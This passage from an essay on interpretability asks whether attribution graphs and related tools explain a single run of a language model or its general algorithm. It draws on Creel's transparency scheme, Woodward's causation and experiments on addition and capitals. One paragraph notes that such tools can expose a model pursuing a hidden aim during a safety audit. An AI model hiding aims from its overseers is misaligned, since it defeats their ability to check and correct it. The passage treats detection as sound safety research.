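Anthropic's graphs do not have this problem, because they hold attention fixed and omit such influences. They also contain somewhat more information about the function than the argument implies. Dividing an edge by the activation of its source gives the weight of the connection. In the toy example, a reader could calculate that both weights are 1 and correctly predict that doubling x₁ would raise the sum from 2 to 3. She could not predict what would happen if x₁ fell to 0, because she would not know the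 threshold. In a real graph, she would also not know which inactive features might switch on, or where the attention heads would attend instead. The main conclusion of Bushnaq and colleagues therefore seems to apply to Anthropic's graphs as well, although the graphs support some predictions about small changes to the same run.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) draws a similar distinction for another kind of graph, built from one run of a model while holding the model's internal routing fixed. The edges measure contribution under the computation that took place, which can differ from causal effect. For example, on the input (1, 1), x₁ contributes 1 to both the AND feature and the OR feature. Removing x₁ lowers the OR feature from 2 to 1, matching its contribution, but lowers the AND feature from 2 to 0.

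Contributions can still be informative. The paper found that the credit assigned to a word followed the word's role in the known circuit rather than which word it was, on a standard test in which a model has to work out which of two people received something. This held for models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. So the edges in a single-run graph can carry information about a mechanism, but they do not by themselves specify how it behaves when the input changes.

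### Whether a graph gives even the run

One could even deny that an attribution graph gives run transparency, because Creel's definition includes the hardware and a graph contains no information about it. If a fault in a chip changed a number while a customer was using a model, a researcher who later ran the same prompt on another machine would get a graph of a run without the fault. If the fault recurred while she was recording, its effect would probably appear as an unusually large error node, but the graph would not show the cause.

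A graph also leaves out how the software picks a token. In *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65% after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the software draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, it will pick something else about a third of the time. The graph can help explain why "football" had some chance, but not why the software picked it on a particular occasion.

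The more serious objection is that a graph shows the steps of the local replacement model, which is a substitute for the language model. Lindsey and colleagues accept that they cannot use graphs to draw conclusions with certainty about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace and often consist of different kinds of units, so they can carry out computations that the original architecture could not represent. Unless researchers already have a fairly clear idea of the form of the original computation, the replacement may learn an entirely different internal structure. The Anthropic researchers similarly admit in *Circuit Tracing* that even a transcoder that made no errors on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, which would only become apparent on unusual inputs.

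The omissions of hardware and random choice do not seem very damaging. They make a graph's run transparency incomplete, but a person who asks why a model answered "Austin" rarely wants to know about its hardware. The substitute raises a different problem, because a graph that misdescribes the steps gives the reader a false belief about the run. How much this matters depends on whether researchers have intervened in the original model and which steps they checked. A graph seems to give partial knowledge of a run if good interventions support it, and a hypothesis otherwise.

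### What knowledge of one run is good for

Even if a graph explains only one run, that can be enough for a developer investigating a particular error, because she already has the prompt that caused it. Suppose a model invents a biography for someone it has never encountered. According to *Circuit Tracing*, explaining this requires finding out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The developer would have to add these features to the graph by hand, but she could then look for what suppressed them, and perhaps find that the person shared a surname with a celebrity. She could understand this error without knowing how the model handles names in general. The groups writing on Neuronpedia hope researchers will be able to debug known problems this way and then correct them, for example by changing the training data.

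Looking closely at a run can also reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for. Creel gives the example of Google researchers who used DeepDream to produce pictures of the features an image classifier associates with dumbbells. The pictures showed forearms and biceps as well as dumbbells. The researchers guessed that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel thinks they would have been unlikely to discover this from the classifier's correct answers alone. She counts the discovery as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the training data.

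Researchers at Goodfire were similarly surprised by an attribution graph. According to Neuronpedia, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to study how it predicts a number greater than 11. Some features were sensible, such as one that is active when the year ends in a number close to 11 and promotes larger numbers. But another feature promotes even numbers when the input is odd, which has no obvious bearing on which number is larger. Someone testing only the model's answers might never have looked for it. The feature could be an artefact of the transcoder, so the graph does not establish that GPT-2 itself uses such a rule, but it gives researchers something specific to check.

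A graph sometimes suggests a hypothesis that is the opposite of what the researchers expected. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But the graph for "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers then changed these features in the original model, and this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

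Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They do not know whether the model improvises in the other half or whether the transcoder lacks the right features. The result therefore does not support the claim that the model always plans its rhymes, though a single well-tested run is enough to show that it sometimes does. They call their case studies "existence proofs", and they suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

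Finding that a model does something even once can matter a great deal in a safety audit. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that aren't clear from its response. If an auditor found that a model had pursued a hidden aim on one prompt, and interventions confirmed it, the developer would have good reason to investigate before knowing how often it happened.

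## The case that a graph already tells part of the algorithm

A record of one run might still contain something general. When a graph leads from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin", it seems to show a method for answering the question as well as an event inside the model. Two of Creel's examples, LIME and DeepDream, give this impression some support. Both are tools that computer scientists use on opaque systems, and she counts LIME as giving a type of functional transparency even though it explains one decision at a time.

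### LIME and DeepDream in Creel's scheme

LIME studies a classifier from the outside. It takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies, records how the classifier responds to each, and fits a simple formula to the responses. Creel's example is a program that diagnoses patients by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors in their records. For one patient, the fitted formula might look like this (the numbers are invented):

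flu score = 0.1 + 0.4 × sneezing + 0.3 × headache − 0.2 × fatigue

Each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. This patient sneezes, has a headache and isn't tired, so the score is 0.8, and the doctor gets a short list of reasons for the diagnosis.

Creel writes that LIME "provides the parts of the algorithm used to make the particular decision", though not the whole algorithm. An attribution graph seems to fit this description better than LIME does. Creel says that the diagnostic program does not really decide in the way LIME's list of symptoms implies, because the program never builds a linear formula. Researchers draw a graph from the model's internal activity and can check its steps by intervening in the model. If LIME supplies parts of the algorithm, it would be odd to deny that a graph does too.

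Creel's classification of LIME may not fit her definition, however. Functional transparency concerns the algorithm of the whole system, and LIME describes neither the whole system nor the procedure it follows. Creel grants that LIME's list does not explain the overall basis for diagnosing flu. She also denies that transparency about single predictions can substitute for transparency about a model, and there she cites the paper that introduced LIME.

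DeepDream makes Creel's scheme look even stranger. As she describes it, researchers start with an image of random noise, make two random changes to it, and keep whichever result the network rates closer to "dumbbell". After many rounds, the picture shows what the network associates with that label in any photograph. This sounds like general knowledge of the learned algorithm, yet her scheme classes it as run transparency, while classing the tool that explains one patient's diagnosis as functional transparency.

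Both decisions make sense if Creel is sorting tools by the kind of thing they reveal, with rules on one side and data and hardware on the other, regardless of how many inputs they cover. Training is also a run of a program, with its own input data, and the arms in DeepDream's pictures revealed something about those data. LIME gives the logic of a decision in terms that a doctor would use. Creel also presents her scheme as a way to get partial transparency where full transparency is impossible, which leaves room for functional knowledge of part of a system. On this reading, a graph whose nodes stand for Texas and for saying a capital could count as partly functional.

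But "part of the algorithm" could mean either a rule that covers some of the inputs or the steps the model took on one input. LIME gives a narrow rule. The formula above predicts a score of 0.5 for the same patient without a headache, and LIME fitted the formula by trying variants like this. Drawing an attribution graph doesn't involve running the model on neighbouring prompts, so the graph gives only the steps. Under Creel's usage, someone could still call the graph partly functional, but that usage provides no reason to expect the same steps on the next prompt.

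### General labels on a single case

Another argument is that a graph is made of features that recur across many texts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku learned its features from about 16 billion tokens of text, and researchers label a feature by reading passages from public collections of documents and conversations. Someone who learns that a "Texas" feature promoted "Austin" on one prompt therefore also knows that the feature is active in other texts about Texas, and might expect it to have a similar effect there.

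A feature contains a small general rule, because its encoder weights determine when it becomes active on any prompt. For addition, the researchers could write this rule out in full by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. According to *Circuit Tracing*, these plots completely describe the features as functions on that set of sums. So a reader of the graph for 36 + 59 can attach general knowledge to each node, but that knowledge comes from the transcoder and the other 9,999 sums, and the graph only shows where to apply it.

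A sentence can also use general terms and still describe a single case. "Penicillin cured her infection" mentions a drug that has cured millions of people, but it is a statement about one patient. A hearer can conclude more from it only by drawing on what they already know about penicillin. In the same way, "the Texas features promoted 'Austin'" describes what happened on the Dallas prompt. It leaves open whether the features do the same when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Houston, even if they are active there.

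The label may also be wrong in a way that matters only for other prompts. When the researchers labelled addition features from text passages alone, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels are accurate on 36 + 59, because the answer is 95. But on 27 + 38, which makes 65, the feature should be active if the mistaken label is right and inactive if the correct one is. Interventions on 36 + 59 would probably not have exposed the mistake, since suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit under either label. The claim about the single case is therefore still true despite the error, but the general claim is false. The researchers wonder how much worse such errors must be among dozens of kinds of refusal features, where no one can list every relevant input.

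Labels are often broader than the features they describe. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although "say 'during'" would be a natural label for many of the features involved. Features in larger transcoders were even narrower. Other features leave out specific cases, such as one for American cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent them.

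Supernode labels depend even more on the prompt. In the Michael Jordan example, the researchers grouped one feature with "Michael Jordan" although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The group's name describes what the feature contributes to that answer, but it would mislead anyone using it to predict when the feature is active.

Automating the labels does not solve the problem. The philosophers Millière and Buckner warn in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that labels written by language models can seem to fit a feature's strongest examples and still be misleading. The Anthropic researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

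Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes means the property of the text that the component stands for. A graph's edges connect components, and labelling one of them "Texas" adds a claim about what it stands for. Millière and Buckner report that mainstream philosophical theories of representation set three conditions for such a claim. The component's activity must carry information about Texas, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be able to misrepresent, for instance by being active when the text concerns some other state. Example passages are evidence of the information, and interventions are evidence of the influence, but a single prompt that the model answers correctly cannot show what misrepresentation would look like.

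### Causes in one case and in general

Interventions provide evidence of what would have happened if an internal state had been different, which edges and labels do not. On the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, causal knowledge is knowledge of this kind. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all the other variables are held fixed at some value. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle would not bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

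Causal claims can be particular or general. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "token causation" for the relation between particular events, such as one injection of novocaine and one patient's numbness. A claim about variables describes how novocaine affects sensation in general. For a language model, "the Texas features made the model output 'Austin' here" is a token claim, while "the activity of the Texas features affects the probability of 'Austin'" is a claim about variables.

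Woodward's definition of causation concerns variables, and it requires only that some intervention would change the effect while other variables are held fixed at some values. One successful intervention on one prompt can meet this requirement. This is probably the best argument that a graph reveals part of the model's algorithm once researchers have tested it, because it leads from a single prompt to a causal claim that is general in form.

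The claim is weak. Knowing that a switch can affect a lamp does not tell anyone whether the switch works when another one is off. Similarly, it could be true that the Texas features affect "Austin" even if they did so only on the prompt about Dallas. Woodward himself asks for more in a good explanation. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* explains that he thinks the explanatory value of a causal relationship depends heavily on its invariance, roughly its stability when other conditions change.

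### Telling AND from OR on one prompt

Interventions can also show how causes combine. From the graph for the input (1, 1) alone, a researcher could not tell whether a feature computes AND, with a threshold of 1.5, or OR, with a threshold of 0.5. She can find out by setting x₁ to 0 inside the model while leaving the prompt unchanged, because only an AND feature would switch off. If she then sets only x₂ to 0, and then both, she will have seen every combination of the two inputs, counting the original run, and learned the whole rule for x₁ and x₂ from a single prompt. Well-chosen interventions therefore answer the earlier objection, which was correct about the graph by itself.

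However, a poorly chosen intervention can hide a cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit in which components A and B both feed into C, and only C is connected to the output. If C requires both A and B (an AND circuit), replacing A's activity with its value from an altered prompt disrupts the output. If either is enough (an OR circuit), the replacement has no effect because B is sufficient on its own. A researcher who tested A and B one at a time might then conclude that neither matters. She could instead start from the altered prompt and restore A's original activity, which brings back the output of an OR circuit but not of an AND circuit.

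*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this contrast to sort connections in real language models. The paper checks the results by removing either one or two connections into the same node and measuring how much the output changes. For AND connections, removing one had about the same effect as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect. In a third group, called ADDER, each connection contributes independently, so removing two had considerably more effect than removing one. Some connections sorted as AND may really belong to the ADDER group.

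The difference between OR and ADDER matters for attribution graphs because a feature passes on an amount as well as switching on and off. The toy OR feature goes from 2 to 1 to 0 as its inputs disappear, so it looks like an adder if you measure only its strength and like OR if you record only whether it is active. Both descriptions are true, and which one matters depends on what the later parts of the model do with the feature's output.

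### How far the evidence reaches

The rule the researcher recovers holds when everything else stays as it was on that prompt. Suppose the feature with a threshold of 1.5 has a third input, x₃, also with a weight of 1, and x₃ is 1 on this prompt. The sum is now x₁ + x₂ + 1, which exceeds 1.5 whenever x₁ or x₂ is on. If she varies only x₁ and x₂, she will correctly find that the feature works like OR on this prompt, but it works like AND on a prompt where x₃ is 0.

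She could vary x₃ too if she knew about it. In a real graph, though, the background includes error nodes, frozen attention patterns and inactive features that might suppress this one if they became active. Interventions on one prompt are therefore evidence about other prompts to the extent that those prompts have a similar background, but the interventions don't show which prompts do.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* presents a graph's nodes as hypotheses about which features matter and its edges as hypotheses about how they matter, and says that experiments on the original model have to validate both. A typical hypothesis describes a short path in one graph, such as feature A activating feature B, which makes token X more likely.

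In experiments on 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 reduced activity along the whole path that works out the last digit, but left the path that estimates the size of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number reduced activity on the size path and left the last-digit path alone. This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the last digit and the approximate size separately on this prompt, which nobody could have learned about its method from the answer 95.

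The same experiments also show how easy it is to generalise too far. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and doubled the 9 to get the last digit (9 + 9 = 18). Suppressing the 9 did not produce the same pattern. The model answered 91, but doubling the 6 would have given 92. The researchers advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

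The tests are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode and checked whether later activity rose or fell, although a graph implies much finer predictions. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result somewhat easier to get. When they added a feature that had not been active on a prompt, they often set it well above its usual level. Perhaps no ordinary prompt would put the model in such a state. Millière and Buckner hold that an intervention supports a hypothesis only if its effect does not come merely from pushing the network outside its training conditions.

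Freezing attention suits a test for direct causes, since Woodward's definition holds the other variables fixed, but it also limits the conclusions. If the feature had been inactive in a normal run, the attention heads might have attended to different tokens, and the model might have behaved differently than it did in the experiment.

Millière and Buckner are nonetheless optimistic about interventions. They argue that testing a model's behaviour, or training a second network to read information from its activity, cannot show what the model uses to produce its answers. Information can be present in the model without affecting the output, and researchers find out whether it does by changing it. An intervention on one prompt can show whether the information affects the output for that prompt.

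Their standard for an algorithmic explanation is higher. It has to identify reusable parts that can be manipulated with systematic effects across many inputs. One of their examples is the induction head, the kind of attention head behind the "Aunt Sally" answer in very small models. It copies whatever word followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas the graph for that prompt contains features for "Sally". Suppressing those features could show that the name mattered to the answer, but not that the model would have copied "Margaret" or "Jane" instead.

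According to Millière and Buckner, a key method for checking whether a proposed algorithm describes a network is the interchange intervention, which requires at least two prompts. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", saves part of its internal activity, and inserts it while the model processes "The capital of Germany is". If the model now answers "Paris", the activity she moved probably carries the identity of the country. She can then make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and check whether it gives the same answer as the model. The share of swaps on which they agree measures how well the algorithm describes the model. To support a claim about capitals in general, she would need swaps between many pairs of countries.

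## The case for building general claims from many prompts or from weights

To learn how a model names capitals in general, a researcher needs evidence from many prompts, or evidence about something that stays the same across prompts, such as the model's weights. Many people who make attribution graphs think researchers can start from single graphs and reach general claims in one of these ways.

Creel's argument against adding up traces does not rule out building general claims from many prompts or from weights. A program may have infinitely many possible inputs, but a narrow class of inputs may be small enough for a computer to run the program on all of them. Although traces do not show how the components relate to each other, a model's weights, which are the same on every prompt, fix those relations.

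### Global weights

The simplest kind of global weight, which *Circuit Tracing* calls a virtual weight, leaves out everything that passes through attention heads. It covers only the direct route up the residual stream, where a connection has the same strength on every prompt. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

V(s→t) = (sum of s's decoder weights for the layers in between) · (t's encoder weights)

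The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target's. Suppose there are two such layers, the source's decoder weights for them are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the target's encoder weights are (3, 1). The decoder weights add up to (1, 2), so V is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. On any prompt where the source has activity 0.4, it contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the target's input by this route.

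A researcher can calculate V without running the model. Doing so for every pair of features would produce what the paper compares to a connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain. The model's map would include the branches that a particular run did not take. The graph for 36 + 59, for example, leaves out the lookup table features for 7 plus 8, but the global weights connect them, like the features for 6 plus 9, to the features for answers ending in 5.

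The map has been useful in a few places. When Lindsey and colleagues looked up the inputs to the general "harmful requests" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features for many specific kinds of harm. A single request would probably have activated only one or two of these. But the researchers mostly found global connections hard to understand.

### Interference and its correction

The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and nearly every feature has some connection to every later one. Two features may even be strongly connected but never active together on real text, so the connection never affects what the model does.

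For example, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in the researchers' 18-layer model led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The researchers also took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample of text might have shown some of those pairs active together.

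One remedy is to weight each connection by how active its source is when its target is active. The paper calls the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large sample of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activity, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activity. (A simpler version counts every token on which the target is active equally. The researchers prefer TWERA because weak activity often has several unrelated meanings.) The following invented numbers show what the correction does to four sources of one target:

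| Source | V | Source's weighted average activity | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| S | −6 | 0 | 0 |

P is interference, and TWERA correctly removes it. In the real example, TWERA removed many of the "say a game name" feature's unrelated connections, while a similar feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top.

R illustrates the first distortion. Its connection is only a tenth as strong as Q's, but R is so active that it ranks above Q. The researchers found that many extremely small weights received strong TWERA values in practice. The ranking accurately reflects how much each source contributes on average, but that average depends on the sample of text as well as on the connection. Replacing a sample of news articles with computer code would produce different values for the same transcoder.

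S illustrates the second. Suppose S is never active with the target because it always switches the target off. Its connection to the target could then be the most important of the four, but TWERA sets it to zero, as it does with P's. This correction could also miss the connections through which features for familiar names keep Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features inactive. Inactive features therefore cause the same problem in the global map as in a single graph.

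Neither V nor TWERA covers effects that pass between tokens. In principle, researchers could calculate another set of weights for every attention head. To use them, they would also have to know which tokens each head attends to and when, and the weights would still omit effects that pass through several heads in a row.

In Creel's terms, the raw weights offer structural transparency, if a network's weights count as its code. But they are mostly the transcoder's code. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that they reveal algorithms of the replacement model, which the original model may not share. TWERA is harder to classify because it combines weights with statistics from many runs. Its simpler version is close to an average over many attribution graphs, restricted to the direct route. In practice, researchers who start from the weights soon need many prompts as well.

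### All the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99

Interference is much less of a problem if researchers consider only features active on one narrow class of prompts. The addition study in *Circuit Tracing* did this, and it is the most complete example of going from one graph to a general account.

The study began with an ordinary graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features respond to the last digit of each number, some to the number itself, and some to its approximate size. Three paths lead from these features to the answer. One uses lookup table features for 6 plus 9 to get the last digit, 5. The other two estimate the sum, one roughly and one more precisely, and lead to features for sums of about 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

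The intervention results were mostly consistent with this. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 or the 9, the model gave the wrong answers 98 and 91. Both were still in the nineties, as one would expect if a separate path supplied the size. Suppressing the lookup table features for 6 plus 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

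The lookup table features are there for a reason that a little algebra can explain. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the first number and the second. Write h(a, b) for its total input on the sum a + b. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the contributions of 1 and 2 as first numbers and of 3 and 4 as second numbers. Now suppose that a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, as a detector for sums of 5 should be. Both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can detect a general sum in one step from the two separate numbers, so the model needs something in between.

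This argument applies to every prompt and doesn't require running any. But it only rules out a one-step method. To find out what the model does instead for sums other than 36 + 59, the researchers had to look at other sums.

The researchers used all 10,000 sums of the form "calc: a+b=". For each feature, they made an operand plot, which shows the feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid with a cell for every pair of numbers. A diagonal line means that the feature depends on the sum of the two numbers. Regularly spaced dots mean that it depends on the numbers' last digits, as with a feature active on 6 + 9, 16 + 9, 6 + 19 and so on.

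Next they kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and calculated the global weights between them. This time most of the connections made sense given the two features' plots, even without a correction like TWERA. Features for a particular number feed into lookup table features, which feed into features for properties of the sum, and these combine into more precise ones. For example, the features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table features for 7 plus 8 and for 6 plus 9. The single prompt's graph was one path through a larger circuit with the same general structure.

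Many features in the addition circuit directly promote the answers that fit what they detect, so a rough-size feature promotes every number in its range. This does not resemble the school method of carrying digits. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. The researchers describe several intermediate rules of thumb rather than one coherent procedure, though other groups have described addition in different terms. A few features are odd, such as one that promotes "simple" numbers, which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

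The full set of sums exposed the mistaken label of the feature for 6 plus 9 and helped with other doubtful labels. The researchers had struggled to distinguish rough-size features that work at different scales using passages of text. They also could not always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in the text. An operand plot settles these questions because it includes the sums on which the feature is inactive.

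### Why addition is a favourable case

Few other tasks would allow this. There are few enough prompts to run them all, and they differ only in two numbers, so a two-dimensional plot can show everything a feature does. The requests that a model might refuse can't all be laid out in a comparable grid. Each sum also has one correct answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 10,000 right. (The 18-layer model, which has similar but less precise features, got 98.6% right.) With a less reliable model, researchers would also have to explain which rule produced the mistakes.

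Addition also suits the method because much of the computation happens at a single token, the equals sign. Global weights cover only effects within one token, so they can capture how lookup table features lead to an answer, but not how attention heads bring the two numbers to the equals sign. If the most important step had been choosing where to attend, as in the multiple-choice question about World War II, the same procedure might have produced a tidy map that omitted that step.

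Even here the evidence is uneven, because the operand plots cover the whole class of sums but the interventions that *Circuit Tracing* describes are on 36 + 59. The connections between features come from the transcoder's weights. To confirm that the original model uses them in the same way, researchers would have to intervene on a good sample of other sums. A stricter test would be to use the general circuit to predict how suppressing a feature changes the answer to an untraced sum.

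Still, the study seems to provide a good deal of functional transparency for this task. A person who understands the circuit can work out which lookup table features apply to 47 + 28 and explain how the model would handle it, without tracing that prompt. But the study covers only sums of two numbers below 100, written in one format, so it falls far short of functional transparency for the whole model.

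### Classes of prompts too large to list

For most other tasks, researchers can only take a sample of prompts. The main difficulty is reading the graphs, which takes much longer than computing them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADAG* that they traced 10,000 addition prompts through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, in about six hours on four graphics processors. An experienced person reportedly needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt, so 10,000 prompts would take about ten years of full-time work. Automated tools are meant to remove this obstacle, and some of them compare prompts in ways that can support a general claim.

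Probe prompting is a tool that groups the features of a graph into supernodes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) start with the graph for one prompt and have a language model write four or five similar prompts about related concepts. They record where each feature is active in each of these prompts, then use fixed rules to assign it a role, such as representing Texas or promoting the word "Austin".

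Comparing even a few prompts can change a feature's label. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in the open model Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. That label fits the first prompt, and the mistake becomes visible only with additional prompts, where the feature is also active on "the" and "as" when the next word is "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore classify it as a feature that promotes "capital".

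Birardi and Paulo then used the labelled features to change the model's answers. For example, to make the model answer Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis, they suppressed features from the Indiana graph and amplified features from the Minnesota graph. They tried this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states. The swap succeeded for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used the most influential features in the graphs, regardless of label.

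The swaps are good evidence that the labels mean something beyond the prompt they came from, because a feature from the Minnesota graph has to work on a prompt about Indiana. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change, which makes success harder to dismiss as a product of the method. However, for each pair they tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features and searched for a suitable strength, with a similar search over strengths for the random features. The 72.8% is therefore the share of pairs for which at least one version of the swap worked, not the success rate of a single fixed rule.

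Success also varied with the subject. Swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs in prompts about book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters, while random features worked for at most 7.6%. One swap meant to change Vermont to Kansas made the model name Hutchinson, which is a city in Kansas but not the capital. The features labelled "Kansas" seem to have represented cities in Kansas more generally. Although the label looked reasonable, a general claim that these features identify the state's capital would be false.

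Arora and colleagues group the model's own neurons, rather than transcoder features, by comparing them across prompts. On each prompt, they calculate which words of the prompt drive a neuron and which answers it promotes or suppresses. Two neurons count as similar on that prompt if they match in both respects. They average these similarities over the prompts where both neurons mattered, sort the neurons into clusters, and have language models write and score a description of each cluster.

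The clusters in ADAG have the same members on every prompt, unlike supernodes that researchers draw up for a single graph, so researchers can test the same cluster repeatedly. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. With one cluster switched off, its top answer was "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the same cluster on a prompt whose answer is Sacramento made "California" the top answer, at 87.1%. On a third prompt, about Georgia, switching it off raised "Georgia" to 96.5%, though "Georgia" seems to have been more probable than "Atlanta" even before the intervention.

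These results support the claim that one group of neurons helps the model move from a state to its capital on more than one prompt. But the group was found by averaging similarities across prompts, which can hide differences between them. Two neurons that work closely together on half of the prompts and have nothing in common on the other half could get the same score as two that are moderately similar throughout. To rule this out, a researcher would have to look at the prompts separately again, or at least at how much the similarities vary.

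Both tools offer a rough kind of functional transparency. They support a description such as "the model finds the state and then its capital" for a stated class of prompts, and they can show where the description fails. They provide much less structural transparency, because they don't explain how the weights carry out either step. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have fully identified the mechanism, and they tested only one model, on prompts that require two steps of factual recall.

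### Taking the weights apart

Decomposing the original model's weights is a more direct way to study what all prompts share. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition.

A layer of a network stores many of its weights in matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. The method writes each matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

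W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is in the incoming numbers and outputs another pattern, u, scaled by that amount. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 3), the piece turns the input (2, 5) into (0, 6). The pieces and a remainder term add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps the remainder small.

Many sets of pieces would add up to the same matrix, so the method needs further conditions. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are important at any one token and each piece does as little as possible. It also requires that removing the unimportant pieces leaves the model's output almost unchanged. To enforce this, the method multiplies each piece by

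m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while a piece with an importance of 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. Some of the values of r are random. For others, an optimiser searches for the combination that damages the output most, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call the method adversarial.

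The decomposition of the model's 24 matrices uses about 10,000 pieces, an average of 205 of which are important at each token. It covers the attention layers, which the transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs don't. For instance, two pieces in the second layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "was". Because the pieces are parts of the original weights, any combination of them is a network that the original architecture could implement.

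The important pieces alone do not fully reproduce the model, because the others also help it predict text. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every piece with an importance above zero and dropped the rest, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

### Combining explanations of separate prompts

The point of allowing any combination of removals is to make explanations of separate prompts add up. Bushnaq and colleagues argue for this with two prompts, x₁ and x₂. Let S₁ be the set of pieces that explains the model's output on x₁, and S₂ the set that explains its output on x₂. If the explanations are to combine, the union of the two sets should still give the right output on both prompts:

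output on x₁ from S₁ ≈ output on x₁ from S₁ and S₂ together

and likewise for x₂. It is not obvious that this will hold. Suppose that on x₁ piece A adds 3 to the score of some word and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both makes no difference, so a weaker test would call both unimportant and leave them out of S₁. Now suppose that x₂ needs A but not B. The combined set contains A without B, and on x₁ the score is wrong by 3. Each explanation passed its own test, but together they misdescribe the model.

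The stricter test detects this because it also removes A and B one at a time. Either removal changes the output on x₁, so both count as important there and belong in S₁. The same requirement rules out a lookup table with a separate invented component for every prompt. The component for x₁ would have to keep giving the right output while any combination of the other prompts' components was switched on, and there is no reason to expect that of invented components.

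If the condition held, researchers could start with single prompts and combine the explanations into accounts of narrow tasks, such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and then into broader ones. This would answer Creel's point about collections of traces, because the pieces and their relations would stay the same as the collection grew. Anthropic's graphs are not guaranteed to have this consistency, because each graph adds back its own errors, which may compensate for different faults on different prompts.

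The existing decomposition meets the condition only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser search for the most harmful way to remove unimportant pieces and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a standard measure called KL divergence, on which 0 means no change:

| Steps of search | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
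| 320 | 40.22 |

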